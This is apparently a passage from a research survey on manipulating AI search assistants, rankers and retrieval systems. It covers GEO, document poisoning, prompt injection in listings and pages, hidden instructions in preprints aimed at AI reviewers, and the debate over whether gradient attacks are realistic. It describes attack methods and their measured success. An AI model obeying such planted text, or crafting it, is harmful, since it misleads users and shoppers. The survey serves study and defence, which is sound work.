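Knowledge of how the assistants choose sources is harder to get. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that they generate new searches each time they answer a question and cite mostly from the top of their own ranking, which differs from Google's and Bing's. It also reports that this hidden process changes from week to week. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that four live assistants had extremely little overlap in the pages they cited for the same prompt. A publisher who finds out what works on one assistant has therefore learned little about the others, and that knowledge may soon be out of date.

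Anyone can ask an assistant a question and read the answer, and companies sell this as a service. Rank trackers regularly repeat a client's chosen searches and report where the client's pages appear. Liu and colleagues found that vendors of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of making a client more visible in AI answers, advertise monitoring of those answers alongside writing and posting content.

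Rank tracking only measures a page's position. It becomes probing when the client edits the page between two readings and keeps the edit if the page rises. This is slow, and the readings are noisy. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 shopping questions to eight assistants three times each, and the three answers agreed on whether to name a given brand in only 71% of cases. Other people's pages also change between readings, so a client can easily credit an edit for a rise that had another cause.

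A tracker's records could also be used to train a substitute model. The advertisements don't show whether any vendor trains one or compares drafts systematically.

### Marketplaces

A seller on a marketplace can probe the ranking only by changing the live listing and searching for it. This is slow, and the results may be personalised, which makes them less reliable.

The tests in *Can It Reach the Generator?* give the ranker only titles and descriptions, as most such tests do. This may exaggerate the effect of text, because real shops also use signals such as ratings and past sales, which a seller can't easily forge. A marketplace can also suspend a seller, whereas a spammer on the open web can start another site.

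The main exception to the black-box label is a shop that ranks with a known open model, since a seller can download the weights.

### Company document search

An attacker is most likely to have the weights when a company builds its whole search system from open models, which it may do to search its own files without sending them to an outside provider. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, argue that white-box access to a reranker is realistic because rerankers are often small, public or easy to reverse-engineer. But they also say that companies typically fine-tune rerankers on their own documents. The fine-tuned weights stay inside the company, so an outsider who downloads the original model has only a good substitute for the target.

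Write access is the bigger obstacle for an outsider. An employee can usually add a document to a shared folder and can test its effect by asking the system questions. A supplier or customer has to get the company to store something they wrote, such as an invoice, a support request or a web page that the system copies.

In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker writes a short account of how new findings overturned the accepted answer to a question, and attributes a false answer to several invented or misquoted authorities. The attacker checks the text on a substitute language model and never contacts the target. When one such document was stored for each question, the target gave the false answer in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

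Lu and colleagues leave open whether a real company would let an attacker add the document. Their three collections were also small. Two held at most 200 genuine passages, and the third held about 9,100. The attack did worst on the largest one, at 61% to 63%. The questions also differed between collections, so size may not be the reason, but in a company with a million files, the false document would have to outrank many more genuine ones.

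### Recommenders with published or leaked code

"Publishing the algorithm" can mean releasing a list of features, a formula or the trained weights. The recommender behind a social media feed often predicts how likely a reader is to react to a post in various ways, and adds up the predictions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\, p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability of action $a$, such as a like or a reply, and the multiplier $w_a$ is how much that action counts. The company chooses the handful of multipliers, while the probabilities come from a trained model with far more weights of its own.

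When X, then called Twitter, published part of its code in 2023, the documentation included the multipliers applied to the predicted probability of each reaction to a post: 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. The release did not include the trained model's weights. This gave people grey-box knowledge, because they could see that a reply counted 27 times as much as an equally probable like, but they couldn't compute how a particular sentence would change the chance of a reply.

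In July 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the whole codebase after a security review and to let third parties check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). A month later the company published the code behind its "For You" feed, including the filters for problematic content, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. A source code release doesn't necessarily include the trained weights, which companies store in separate files. Without the promised check, outsiders can't be sure that the live feed runs the published version.

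Leaks from two search engines exposed details of their ranking systems, but neither would let an attacker compute the gradient of the live ranking. In January 2023, somebody posted about 45 gigabytes of source code from the Russian company Yandex. The code listed 1,922 ranking factors and included numerical coefficients for a simple linear formula, but nearly all the trained models that combined the factors were missing. In 2024, Google accidentally published internal documentation describing more than 14,000 attributes of pages, sites and links, some of them based on clicks. The documentation didn't show how much each attribute counted, or whether Google's ranking used it at all.

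Such information can still be useful. An attacker who learns that clicks or replies affect ranking may buy fake ones instead of changing the text. But buying them requires a different capability from write access, and we can learn little about it from attacks on text.

### Automated screening

Someone who applies for a job or submits a paper writes the whole document but usually gets one attempt and one decision. They rarely know whether a language model will read it, let alone which one. They could test the document on a public chatbot as a substitute for the unknown model. A job applicant can get a little more feedback by applying to many employers that use the same software, but a rejection can have many causes.

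Attackers have tried to manipulate AI reviewers even without access to the underlying models. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 computer science preprints, with lead authors from 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews. It isn't known whether the instructions improved any reviews.

### Between publication and ranking

Before a system can retrieve a blender page, it has to fetch the page, extract the text, split long text into chunks and index each chunk separately. An edit to the page can fail at any of these steps, or later at retrieval or reranking.

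Chunking can cut an attacker's passage in two. Suppose the system cuts every $c$ words, without overlap, and the attacker doesn't know where the cuts fall. A passage of $m$ words, with $m$ no larger than $c$, then gets cut with probability

$$\frac{m-1}{c}$$

With chunks of 300 words, this is 33% for a 100-word passage and 4% for a 13-word sentence, so short insertions have an advantage.

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks on systems that retrieve documents before answering lost much of their effect when the systems split documents into chunks. Researchers had often tested these attacks on documents too short to need splitting. Slightly rewording the user's query could also halve an attack's success.

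Hu and colleagues' own attack fine-tunes a language model to write the text $p$ for a user query $q$ and a desired result $\alpha$. The training rewards the writer with

$$R = R_{\text{ret}}(p; q) + R_{\text{gen}}(p; q, \alpha) + R_{\text{lex}}(p; q, \alpha) + R_{\text{ppl}}(p)$$

The first term measures how well the text matches the user's query, using keywords and several embedding models. The second checks whether a substitute language model produces the desired result after reading the text. The third rewards text that still works when the user's wording changes, and the last rewards text that reads naturally. The training also prepares the text for pages being split in unknown ways.

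In this attack, the attacker has no access to the target and does not probe it. Under realistic conditions, the attack was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at producing a chosen wrong answer, and up to six times as effective at shifting an opinion. So chunking is a weaker defence than the failures of earlier attacks suggest, at least against an attacker who plans for it. These were laboratory tests of answers, and it is unclear how much of the advantage would carry over to a ranked list.

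*Can It Reach the Generator?* follows product attacks through a whole pipeline, using user queries and products from an Amazon dataset. A retriever picked ten products, the open model Qwen3-8B reranked them and kept five, and the same model then recommended three. Each attack tried to promote the product that had ranked tenth. The table gives averages over a keyword retriever and an embedding retriever.

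| Attack | What the attacker uses | Target still retrieved | Target recommended, retrieval guaranteed | Target recommended, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | Write access only | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Tree search | Probes | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Added review (Jin and colleagues) | Probes | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Added argument (Jin and colleagues) | Probes | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| StealthRank | Weights | 77% | 2% | 1% |
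| Rank Anything First | Weights | 77% | 2% | 2% |
| Strategic text sequence | Weights | 71% | 1% | 1% |

The fixed instruction lost the most at retrieval because it made the listing match the user query less closely. The added argument did better in the full pipeline than with guaranteed retrieval because it repeats the user query several times, which raises the listing's rank in retrieval.

The paper concludes that gradient attacks mostly fail before they reach the model that writes the answer. They failed mainly at the reranker, which put the target in its top five in at most 8% of cases. Retrieval can't be the main reason, because the attacks hardly worked even when retrieval was guaranteed. The attackers had the exact weights of Qwen3-8B but optimised their text for the final recommendation, and reranking is a different task with a different prompt.

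The attacks that survived all had feedback from the target system. A seller on a real marketplace would get that feedback slowly or have to test attacks on another model, so 40% to 54% is probably too high for most sellers. The researchers also chose Qwen3-8B partly because it is easy to manipulate.

They then fine-tuned a small detector on examples of the seven attacks, and it caught nearly all of them in new listings. When one listing in ten was an attack, about 29% of the flagged listings were honest. Real attacks are presumably rarer. The test with equal numbers of attacks and honest listings implies that the detector wrongly flags about 3% of honest listings. At that rate, if one listing in 1,000 were an attack, it would flag around 30 honest listings for every attack it caught.

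Yang and colleagues found that a reranker can be a strong filter even if its developers never trained it on attacks. They fine-tuned rerankers on ordinary documents and tested them against attacks meant to produce wrong answers to factual questions. Adding one of these rerankers cut the success rate of prompt injection from 67.2% to 2.4%, and that of an attack that calls the right answer outdated from 85.8% to 3.0%. The success rate of plain disinformation, which contains no instruction, fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%.

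The reranker may not account for the whole effect. Many of these attacks copy the user query into the document so that the system retrieves that document. Yang and colleagues added the query to every candidate before reranking, which removes that advantage. Their own attack is designed to get past the reranker. It uses a language model to write an authoritative paragraph that states the wrong answer at the start, then uses the reranker's gradients to alter about 1% of the text.

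Reaching the last stage doesn't guarantee success either. In one test in *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 selected pages reached the top five results, but the researchers could not confirm that the instructions in them had hijacked any answers. The test used two small models, and a few cases were too ambiguous to judge.

### Tests on live search

Spammers have been manipulating ordinary search engines for decades. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 cases in which a real spam site had reached Google's top 50 results. The sites used techniques such as keyword stuffing, link farms and cloaking (showing search engines a different page from the one people see). The researchers then entered the same searches into nine AI search tools.

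The tools blocked 99.78% of the attacks. Out of every 1,000 attempts, they declined to search in about 157, failed to retrieve the site in 828, retrieved but didn't cite it in 13, and cited it in 2. The manipulation was the work of real spammers, but they had aimed it at Google. The result is also weaker evidence of detection than it seems, because AI search tools usually read far fewer than 50 pages, so an honest page in 40th place on Google would often be missing too. ChatGPT refused to search at a high rate partly because many of the test searches contained terms for illegal goods.

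Chen and colleagues also built 450 websites to test strategies aimed at AI search. Two of the strategies doubled the baseline rate of manipulation. One filled a page with searches that an assistant was likely to generate from the user's question, and the other divided the text into segments. The attacker in these experiments controls websites but can't see an assistant's intermediate steps. Since the assistants reword most questions in a fairly standard way, an outsider can guess some of the hidden searches.

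To test whether ordinary accounts are enough for an attack, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on nine public platforms in April 2026. The articles were about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. Within seven days, eight of the ten AI search platforms tested had cited an article about the invented concept.

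The researchers had only write access in this experiment, and the concept was the easiest possible case because no other pages mentioned it. Only three of the ten platforms cited an article about the invented product. The table gives the results for each topic, counting only answers from the day a platform first cited the researchers' articles on that topic.

| Topic | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated its distinctive content |
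|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The second row matters most to a seller. The assistants cited the product articles fairly often but seldom repeated the articles' claims. Liu and colleagues don't claim they could reliably change a ranking or recommendation.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In a separate comparison, one article on a site that an assistant often cites had more effect than over 20 similar posts on a site it rarely cites. Forty posts on the researchers' own WordPress site produced no citation within a week.

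*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) describes a benchmark that comes closer to measuring rank on the live web. The benchmark has assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini rank fictional products whose pages are published online. Products of the same brand share specifications and have nearly the same price, so differences in their positions should mostly reflect the wording. The products belong to 80 uncommon categories, which avoids interference from real brands but removes the competition that a common product, such as a blender, would face.

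### Manipulation on Reddit

Reddit lets outsiders add text to pages that AI assistants already read. In 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these products had been covertly promoting them there so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). This is a real case of manipulation, and it required only a Reddit account. The evidence is the moderators' own account, which doesn't show how often the posts changed a chatbot's answer.

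An experiment suggests such posts could work. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI agents that search many pages and write a report. Adding as few as 13 words to one page got agents to retrieve the attacker's text in 57% to 76% of runs and cite it in 38% to 51% of reports. Removing all user-generated pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

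According to Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*, the researchers inserted the text into genuine pages on the way to the agent, without ever posting it on Reddit. The text therefore didn't have to survive moderators or downvotes, or wait for a search engine to index it. A 13-word comment might well escape a moderator's notice, but we can't tell from this experiment how long it would last.

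### A paid network in China

Most commercial manipulation is hard to see from outside because each article looks ordinary. Tang and colleagues investigated one operation by paying a vendor to promote a fictitious company. They looked up the other brands promoted by the two accounts that published the articles, then searched for more accounts promoting those brands. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared article titles with other accounts, or posted about a client at the same time as other accounts.

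The study analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. The median account on the video platform Bilibili had nine followers, so the articles can hardly have been meant for followers. Many were ranked lists with the client at the top. On Bilibili, such lists and similar buying guides grew from 16% of the promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search.

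The researchers then asked nine assistants from China and the United States shopping questions. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rose to 7.2% when counting likely copies on other sites, and to 20% when counting every page that named the relevant client, including genuine coverage. On Wenxin, the three figures were 18%, 22% and 38%.

In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brand in each category in 68%. The articles may not have caused the client mentions, because some clients are well known anyway and those that published more articles weren't named more often. The assistants named a client in 59% of answers when they cited a page that mentioned it and in 15% otherwise, but a brand's popularity would produce the same pattern.

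The evidence of influence is stronger for one campaign, in which a bicycle brand's promoters had spread a ranking of "one king and four queens" with their client as king. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road bikes, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. More than half of the pages it cited had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

All of this required only write access, on a large scale. The vendor may also have monitored the assistants' answers, but we can't tell from the articles. Buying such access can be cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 for a separate test order. The vendor published 13 posts about an invented research topic on five platforms, and one AI search platform cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it is weak evidence of how often such services work.

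The network also changed its methods when the practice became public. In March 2026 a Chinese consumer-rights programme showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. On Bilibili, the share of the network's promotional articles with titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until September, when it switched within days to articles that called such rankings misleading and then explained the brand's "real" standing. The switch coincided with a government bulletin against such marketing, but Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the vendor was evading regulators or its client had asked for something new.

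## Whether white-box results tell us about real risk

The usual argument against white-box research on rankers is that operators keep their weights secret, so outsiders can't carry out attacks that need the weights, and we learn little about real risk by testing them. If this realism argument is right, an operator can ignore gradient attacks and spend the whole security budget on defending against probing, false claims and prompt injection.

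### Evidence that attackers use simple methods

The best-known support for the argument comes from outside research on ranking. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly fool machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give little priority to defences against cleverer ones. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients.

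Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. The *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* website has screenshots of 100 of the evasive pages.

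A contest in 2021 gave similar results. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't see inside, with as few probes as possible. The winners needed 320 probes and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) makes the argument in terms of risk management, multiplying the probability of an attack by its cost. It puts the probability of white-box attacks near zero because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. Someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to mislead a diagnostic model could alter the patient's record instead. Similarly, a blender seller with an accomplice inside a shop might have no need for gradients if the accomplice can move the blender up the ranking directly.

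Researchers still make this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, calls gradient attacks impractical in that field, citing Apruzzese and colleagues. It adds that outsiders can't easily probe an intrusion detector, which isn't true of a search engine. The known cases of manipulated AI answers, such as the Reddit posts and the Chinese promotion network, also fit the argument because they required only write access.

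### Attacks that nobody would notice

The phishing evidence has a gap because the researchers examined only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind selects such pages. (Three people worked on both this paper and the earlier one, so it may be the same detector.) The detector computes its confidence that a page imitates a brand. It treats the page as phishing if the confidence is high and as harmless if it is low, and sends the page to a human only if the confidence is in between.

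A gradient attack that worked well would lower the confidence enough that the page would never reach the human. The list of uncertain pages is therefore a poor place to look for skilled attacks, since it would mostly contain attacks that only partly worked. The incident database has a similar limitation, because somebody has to notice an attack before they can report it.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the search for gradient attacks a "probatio diabolica", a demand for nearly impossible proof, and saying that attackers may compute gradients after all.

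Skilled attacks on a ranker would be even easier to miss than phishing, because a phishing victim may notice the missing money, but a shopper who buys the second-best blender probably never finds out. The evidence is also from 2022, and several teams have since released code for gradient attacks on language-model rankers. That evidence is a good reason to deal with simple attacks first, but it only weakly supports the claim that nobody uses gradients.

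### How well operators hide their weights

Many operators keep their weights secret, but many others build on open models. Raff and colleagues assign a low probability to white-box attacks, but that estimate is for an attacker who knows everything about the system and has a copy of the training data. A seller who downloads the open model that a shop uses, without its training data, is a grey-box attacker in their scheme, and they rate grey-box attacks that fool a running model as realistic.

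They also make two exceptions for white-box attacks. One is a security breach. A facial recognition company, for example, misconfigured a web service and left its training data and code open to anyone. The other is a model that a company ships to its users. Researchers took apart a detector that the antivirus firm Cylance sold to home users, found strings of text it associated with harmless programs, and added them to malware to make it look harmless. A ranker that runs on a shopper's phone would be exposed in the same way. Leaks have so far been less useful to attackers of search engines, since the Yandex and Google leaks contained few or no trained models.

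Even a large company may use public weights where attackers have a strong motive. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, a model that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can choose the right malware scanner. Gmail was running the same weights that Google had published. The researchers adapted greedy coordinate gradient, the algorithm behind the strategic text sequence, to change only bytes that don't affect how a file works. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases.

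Nasr and colleagues then sent a malicious PDF to their own account, with Gmail's permission, and Gmail delivered it. Fooling Magika was only part of the attack, because they also chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed, removed its file extension and altered it to get past older file-type checks. They agree that criminals have rarely used gradients against deployed systems, but their test shows that a white-box threat model can be realistic for a system of this size.

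Insiders are another exception. An employee who could change the ranking directly might still prefer to copy the weights, because changing the ranking may leave a record, while a seller can use the weights to optimise text at home without leaving one.

### What secret weights prevent

Attackers can use substitute models, so keeping a ranker's weights secret weakens gradient attacks without making them impossible. The size of this effect has varied a lot between rankers.

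Nasr and colleagues measured how much keeping the weights secret protects Magika. They retrained the model from a different random starting point and withheld the new weights from the attacker. An attack that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the weights. But an attacker who trained several substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them regained much of the lost success rate.

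The researchers then developed a stronger defence, which Gmail adopted. Even an attacker with a lot of computing power succeeded against it only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. A malware writer can change as many bytes as they like if the file still works, so this isn't a hard limit. Nasr and colleagues wanted only to make attacks difficult enough that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system.

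### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

An operator would have another reason to run white-box tests even if no attacker ever had the weights. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in the 19th century that a secure military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. The paper accepts secrecy as one protection among several but warns against making it the main one.

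*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. A defence may rely on a limited secret, such as random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input, if its developers can justify keeping it secret. An attacker can't predict these numbers even if they know how the system draws them. Shuffling the shortlist before a language model ranks it meets this standard.

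It is less clear whether weights or a ranking prompt make good secrets. A good secret is hard to guess, is easy to replace, and doesn't get revealed through ordinary use. Weights are impossible to guess but hard to replace, and an attacker can learn enough about them from a ranker's public output to train a substitute. A ranking prompt is easy to replace, but an attacker may be able to guess roughly what it contains or get the model to reveal it.

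Testing against an attacker who adapts also helps operators see which defences to trust. An operator who had run only Ben-Tov and Sharif's standard attack might have trusted their perplexity filter as much as their filter for long vectors, but only the filter for long vectors still worked well once the attack adapted. Operators who host their own ranker can usually run such tests because they already have the weights, but those who rent a model from OpenAI can't.

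Researchers have often skipped this step. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same problem with defences against prompt injection.

A defence that fails a white-box test may still be worth having. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. Strong defences can also reduce accuracy, and Raff and colleagues calculate when a more robust but less accurate model is worth using. If a model is right about 95% of ordinary inputs, 1% of inputs are attacks that always fool it, and all errors are equally harmful, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. A defence that lowers accuracy by a full point would therefore do more harm than good, even before counting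 the cost of training it.

### When a gradient attack fails

An operator might run StealthRank on its own ranker, see almost no effect and conclude that the ranker is safe. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains why this is a mistake. A model can resist an attack because it has few weaknesses, or because it has many that the attack fails to find. The paper calls the second case obscurity to that attack. For a ranker, we could write it as

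$$\text{obscurity to attack } a = G_{\max} - G_a$$

where $G_a$ is the average rank gain from attack $a$ and $G_{\max}$ is the largest average gain that any permitted text could achieve.

Nobody knows $G_{\max}$, but any successful attack gives a lower bound on it. In GEO-BENCH, StealthRank gained 0.031 on Llama-3.1-8B and tree search gained 0.179 on the same targets. The ranker's obscurity to StealthRank was therefore at least 0.148, and an operator who had tried only StealthRank would have missed most of the possible gain.

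Some defences make gradients useless without removing the weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes attacks on nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and seven of the defences failed. A ranking pipeline can also hide its gradients by accident. For instance, when a retriever passes only its top 20 items to a reranker, a small change to the item in 40th place has no effect on the final list, so the gradient is zero, but a larger edit might still get the item into the top 20.

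The weak results of gradient attacks on rankers therefore don't support the realism argument.

### Black-box attacks can be unrealistic too

Black-box attackers use the same interface as ordinary users, but they can stand out by sending thousands of nearly identical searches. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the first layers of Facebook's four-layer spam detector are there to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on probing. The detector's response is also delayed and combines the results of several layers, so a spammer may not know which change helped.

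The number of probes is also a poor measure of effort. In the phishing contest, the winning team used the fewest probes but submitted last, while the third-placed team used almost twice as many and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own work.

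Other assumptions can favor the attacker as much as white-box access does. Some black-box attacks assume the attacker knows the exact user query, and most assume the attacker's text will be retrieved. Assuming retrieval made the fixed instruction in *Can It Reach the Generator?* look about three times as effective as it was in the full pipeline. A seller who downloads the open model a shop uses and runs published attack code may need less than a black-box attacker who has to send thousands of probes and know what each shopper will type.

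### An illustrative assessment

Instead of relying on the label, an operator can estimate how likely each step of an attack is. A rough score for an attack is

$$\text{score} = \Pr(\text{access}) \times \Pr(\text{reaches the ranker}) \times \text{gain}$$

where the gain is the normalised rank gain of an edited listing that reaches the ranker.

Suppose a shop keeps its model and ranking prompt secret. An attacker must know both to add an optimised suffix to a listing, but needs neither for a plain rewrite. The probabilities in the table are invented. The suffix gets the maximum gain of 1 in the first and third rows, as if it always moved a listing from last place to first. The rewrite gets the 0.125 that Nimase and colleagues measured for their best rewriting style.

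| Attack | Chance of access | Chance of reaching the ranker | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, model and prompt secret | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Rewrite | 1 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Suffix, model and prompt public | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Suffix, model and prompt public, with StealthRank's measured gain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

If the shop keeps its model and prompt secret, the rewrite scores more than four times as high as the suffix, even though the suffix is eight times as effective when it works. If the shop publishes both, the suffix scores more than four times as high as the rewrite. The two attacks score the same when the chance of access is 22.5%.

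Even when everything is public, the suffix would need a gain above 0.225 to overtake the rewrite. That is more than tree search achieved, and more than any gradient attack has achieved in GEO-BENCH. With StealthRank's measured gain, the suffix stays far behind. But Nimase and colleagues ran StealthRank without the deployed prompt, so a shop should test the attack with its own prompt before publishing it.

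The score counts an edit as harmless if the edited listing never reaches the ranker, even though dropping out of the search results hurts the seller. It also leaves out what an attack costs and how rivals respond.

### Costs and repeated competition

Nestaas and colleagues found a prisoner's dilemma among sellers, but their experiment covered only a single round. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two sellers who compete indefinitely and decide in each round whether to attack. The market is worth 1 per round. An attack costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the market shrinks to $\beta$, because users get worse answers, and the sellers split it. If neither succeeds, they split the full market. A seller's expected profit per round is then as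 follows.

| | Rival refrains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller refrains** | $\frac{1}{2}$ | $\frac{1-p}{2}$ |
| **Seller attacks** | $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2} - c$ | $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2} - c$ |

Suppose that after one attack, both sellers attack in every later round. The threat of this keeps them both honest if

$$\delta \geq \frac{p - 2c}{p + (1-\beta)p^2}$$

where $\delta$ is how much they value next round's profit compared with this round's. A $\delta$ of 0.6 means that a dollar next round is worth 60 cents now.

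A higher cost always makes restraint easier, but a lower success rate can make it harder. With $c = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the $\delta$ required for restraint is 0.58 when attacks succeed 90% of the time, 0.62 when they succeed 50% of the time and 0.45 when they succeed 20% of the time. Two blender sellers with a $\delta$ of 0.6 would refrain at 90%, attack at 50% and refrain at 20%. At 90%, a long fight would ruin the market for both, so neither wants to start one. A defence that cuts the success rate from 90% to 50% makes the fight less destructive, which can lead the sellers to attack.

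Some defences also have no effect on the incentive to attack. If these sellers can choose how strong an attack to use, the most profitable one succeeds about 56% of the time, so a defence that caps success at 60% doesn't affect their choice. The cap has to be below about 38% before they prefer not to attack. Hu calls the range where a cap is useless a "futile defense region".

Cheap attacks are the hardest to deter. If an attack costs nothing and succeeds 10% of the time, the required $\delta$ is 0.94, so only very patient sellers would refrain. This matches the worked assessment, where the weak rewrite was the bigger risk because anyone could use it. A one-time cost, such as building a tool for gradient attacks, deters sellers less than the same cost paid every round. In the example with a 50% success rate, switching from a per-round cost to a one-time cost raises the required $\delta$ from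 0.62 to 0.73.

Access to the weights can still matter in this model even when it is rare. If the sellers differ, restraint lasts only as long as the seller with the most to gain from attacking holds back. One seller whose access makes attacks more successful or cheaper could start attacking and lead the other to do the same.

Hu's estimates of real costs and success rates are rough. The costs come from Pfrommer and colleagues, who spent about $15, $50 and $450 with different providers. Hu treats each sum as one seller's cost, but each sum covered attacks on many products, so the computing cost per product is much lower. For success rates, Hu converts average ranks from the StealthRank paper into probabilities of 0.80 to 0.95. That method counts a product that was already near the top as a success, and StealthRank did far worse in GEO-BENCH, which Hu co-wrote.

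Hu also extends the model to many sellers and concludes that restraint gets easier once many of them attack, because the winners have to share the market. The formula for this gives an attacker a share whenever anyone's attack succeeds, even if their own fails, so it doesn't reproduce the two-seller payoffs. Correcting it might not change the conclusion, but a seller has a strong temptation to attack when many others are honest. In a market of ten, an attack that costs 0.05 and succeeds half the time raises a lone attacker's expected profit from 0.1 to 0.5, so restraint may be hardest to establish in crowded markets.

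The model also assumes that sellers can see each other's attacks after every round. Hu acknowledges that real sellers see only public signals such as rankings and citations, which makes restraint harder to enforce. If a blender falls from second place to fifth, its seller can't tell whether a rival attacked, a rival wrote a better description or the shop changed its ranker.
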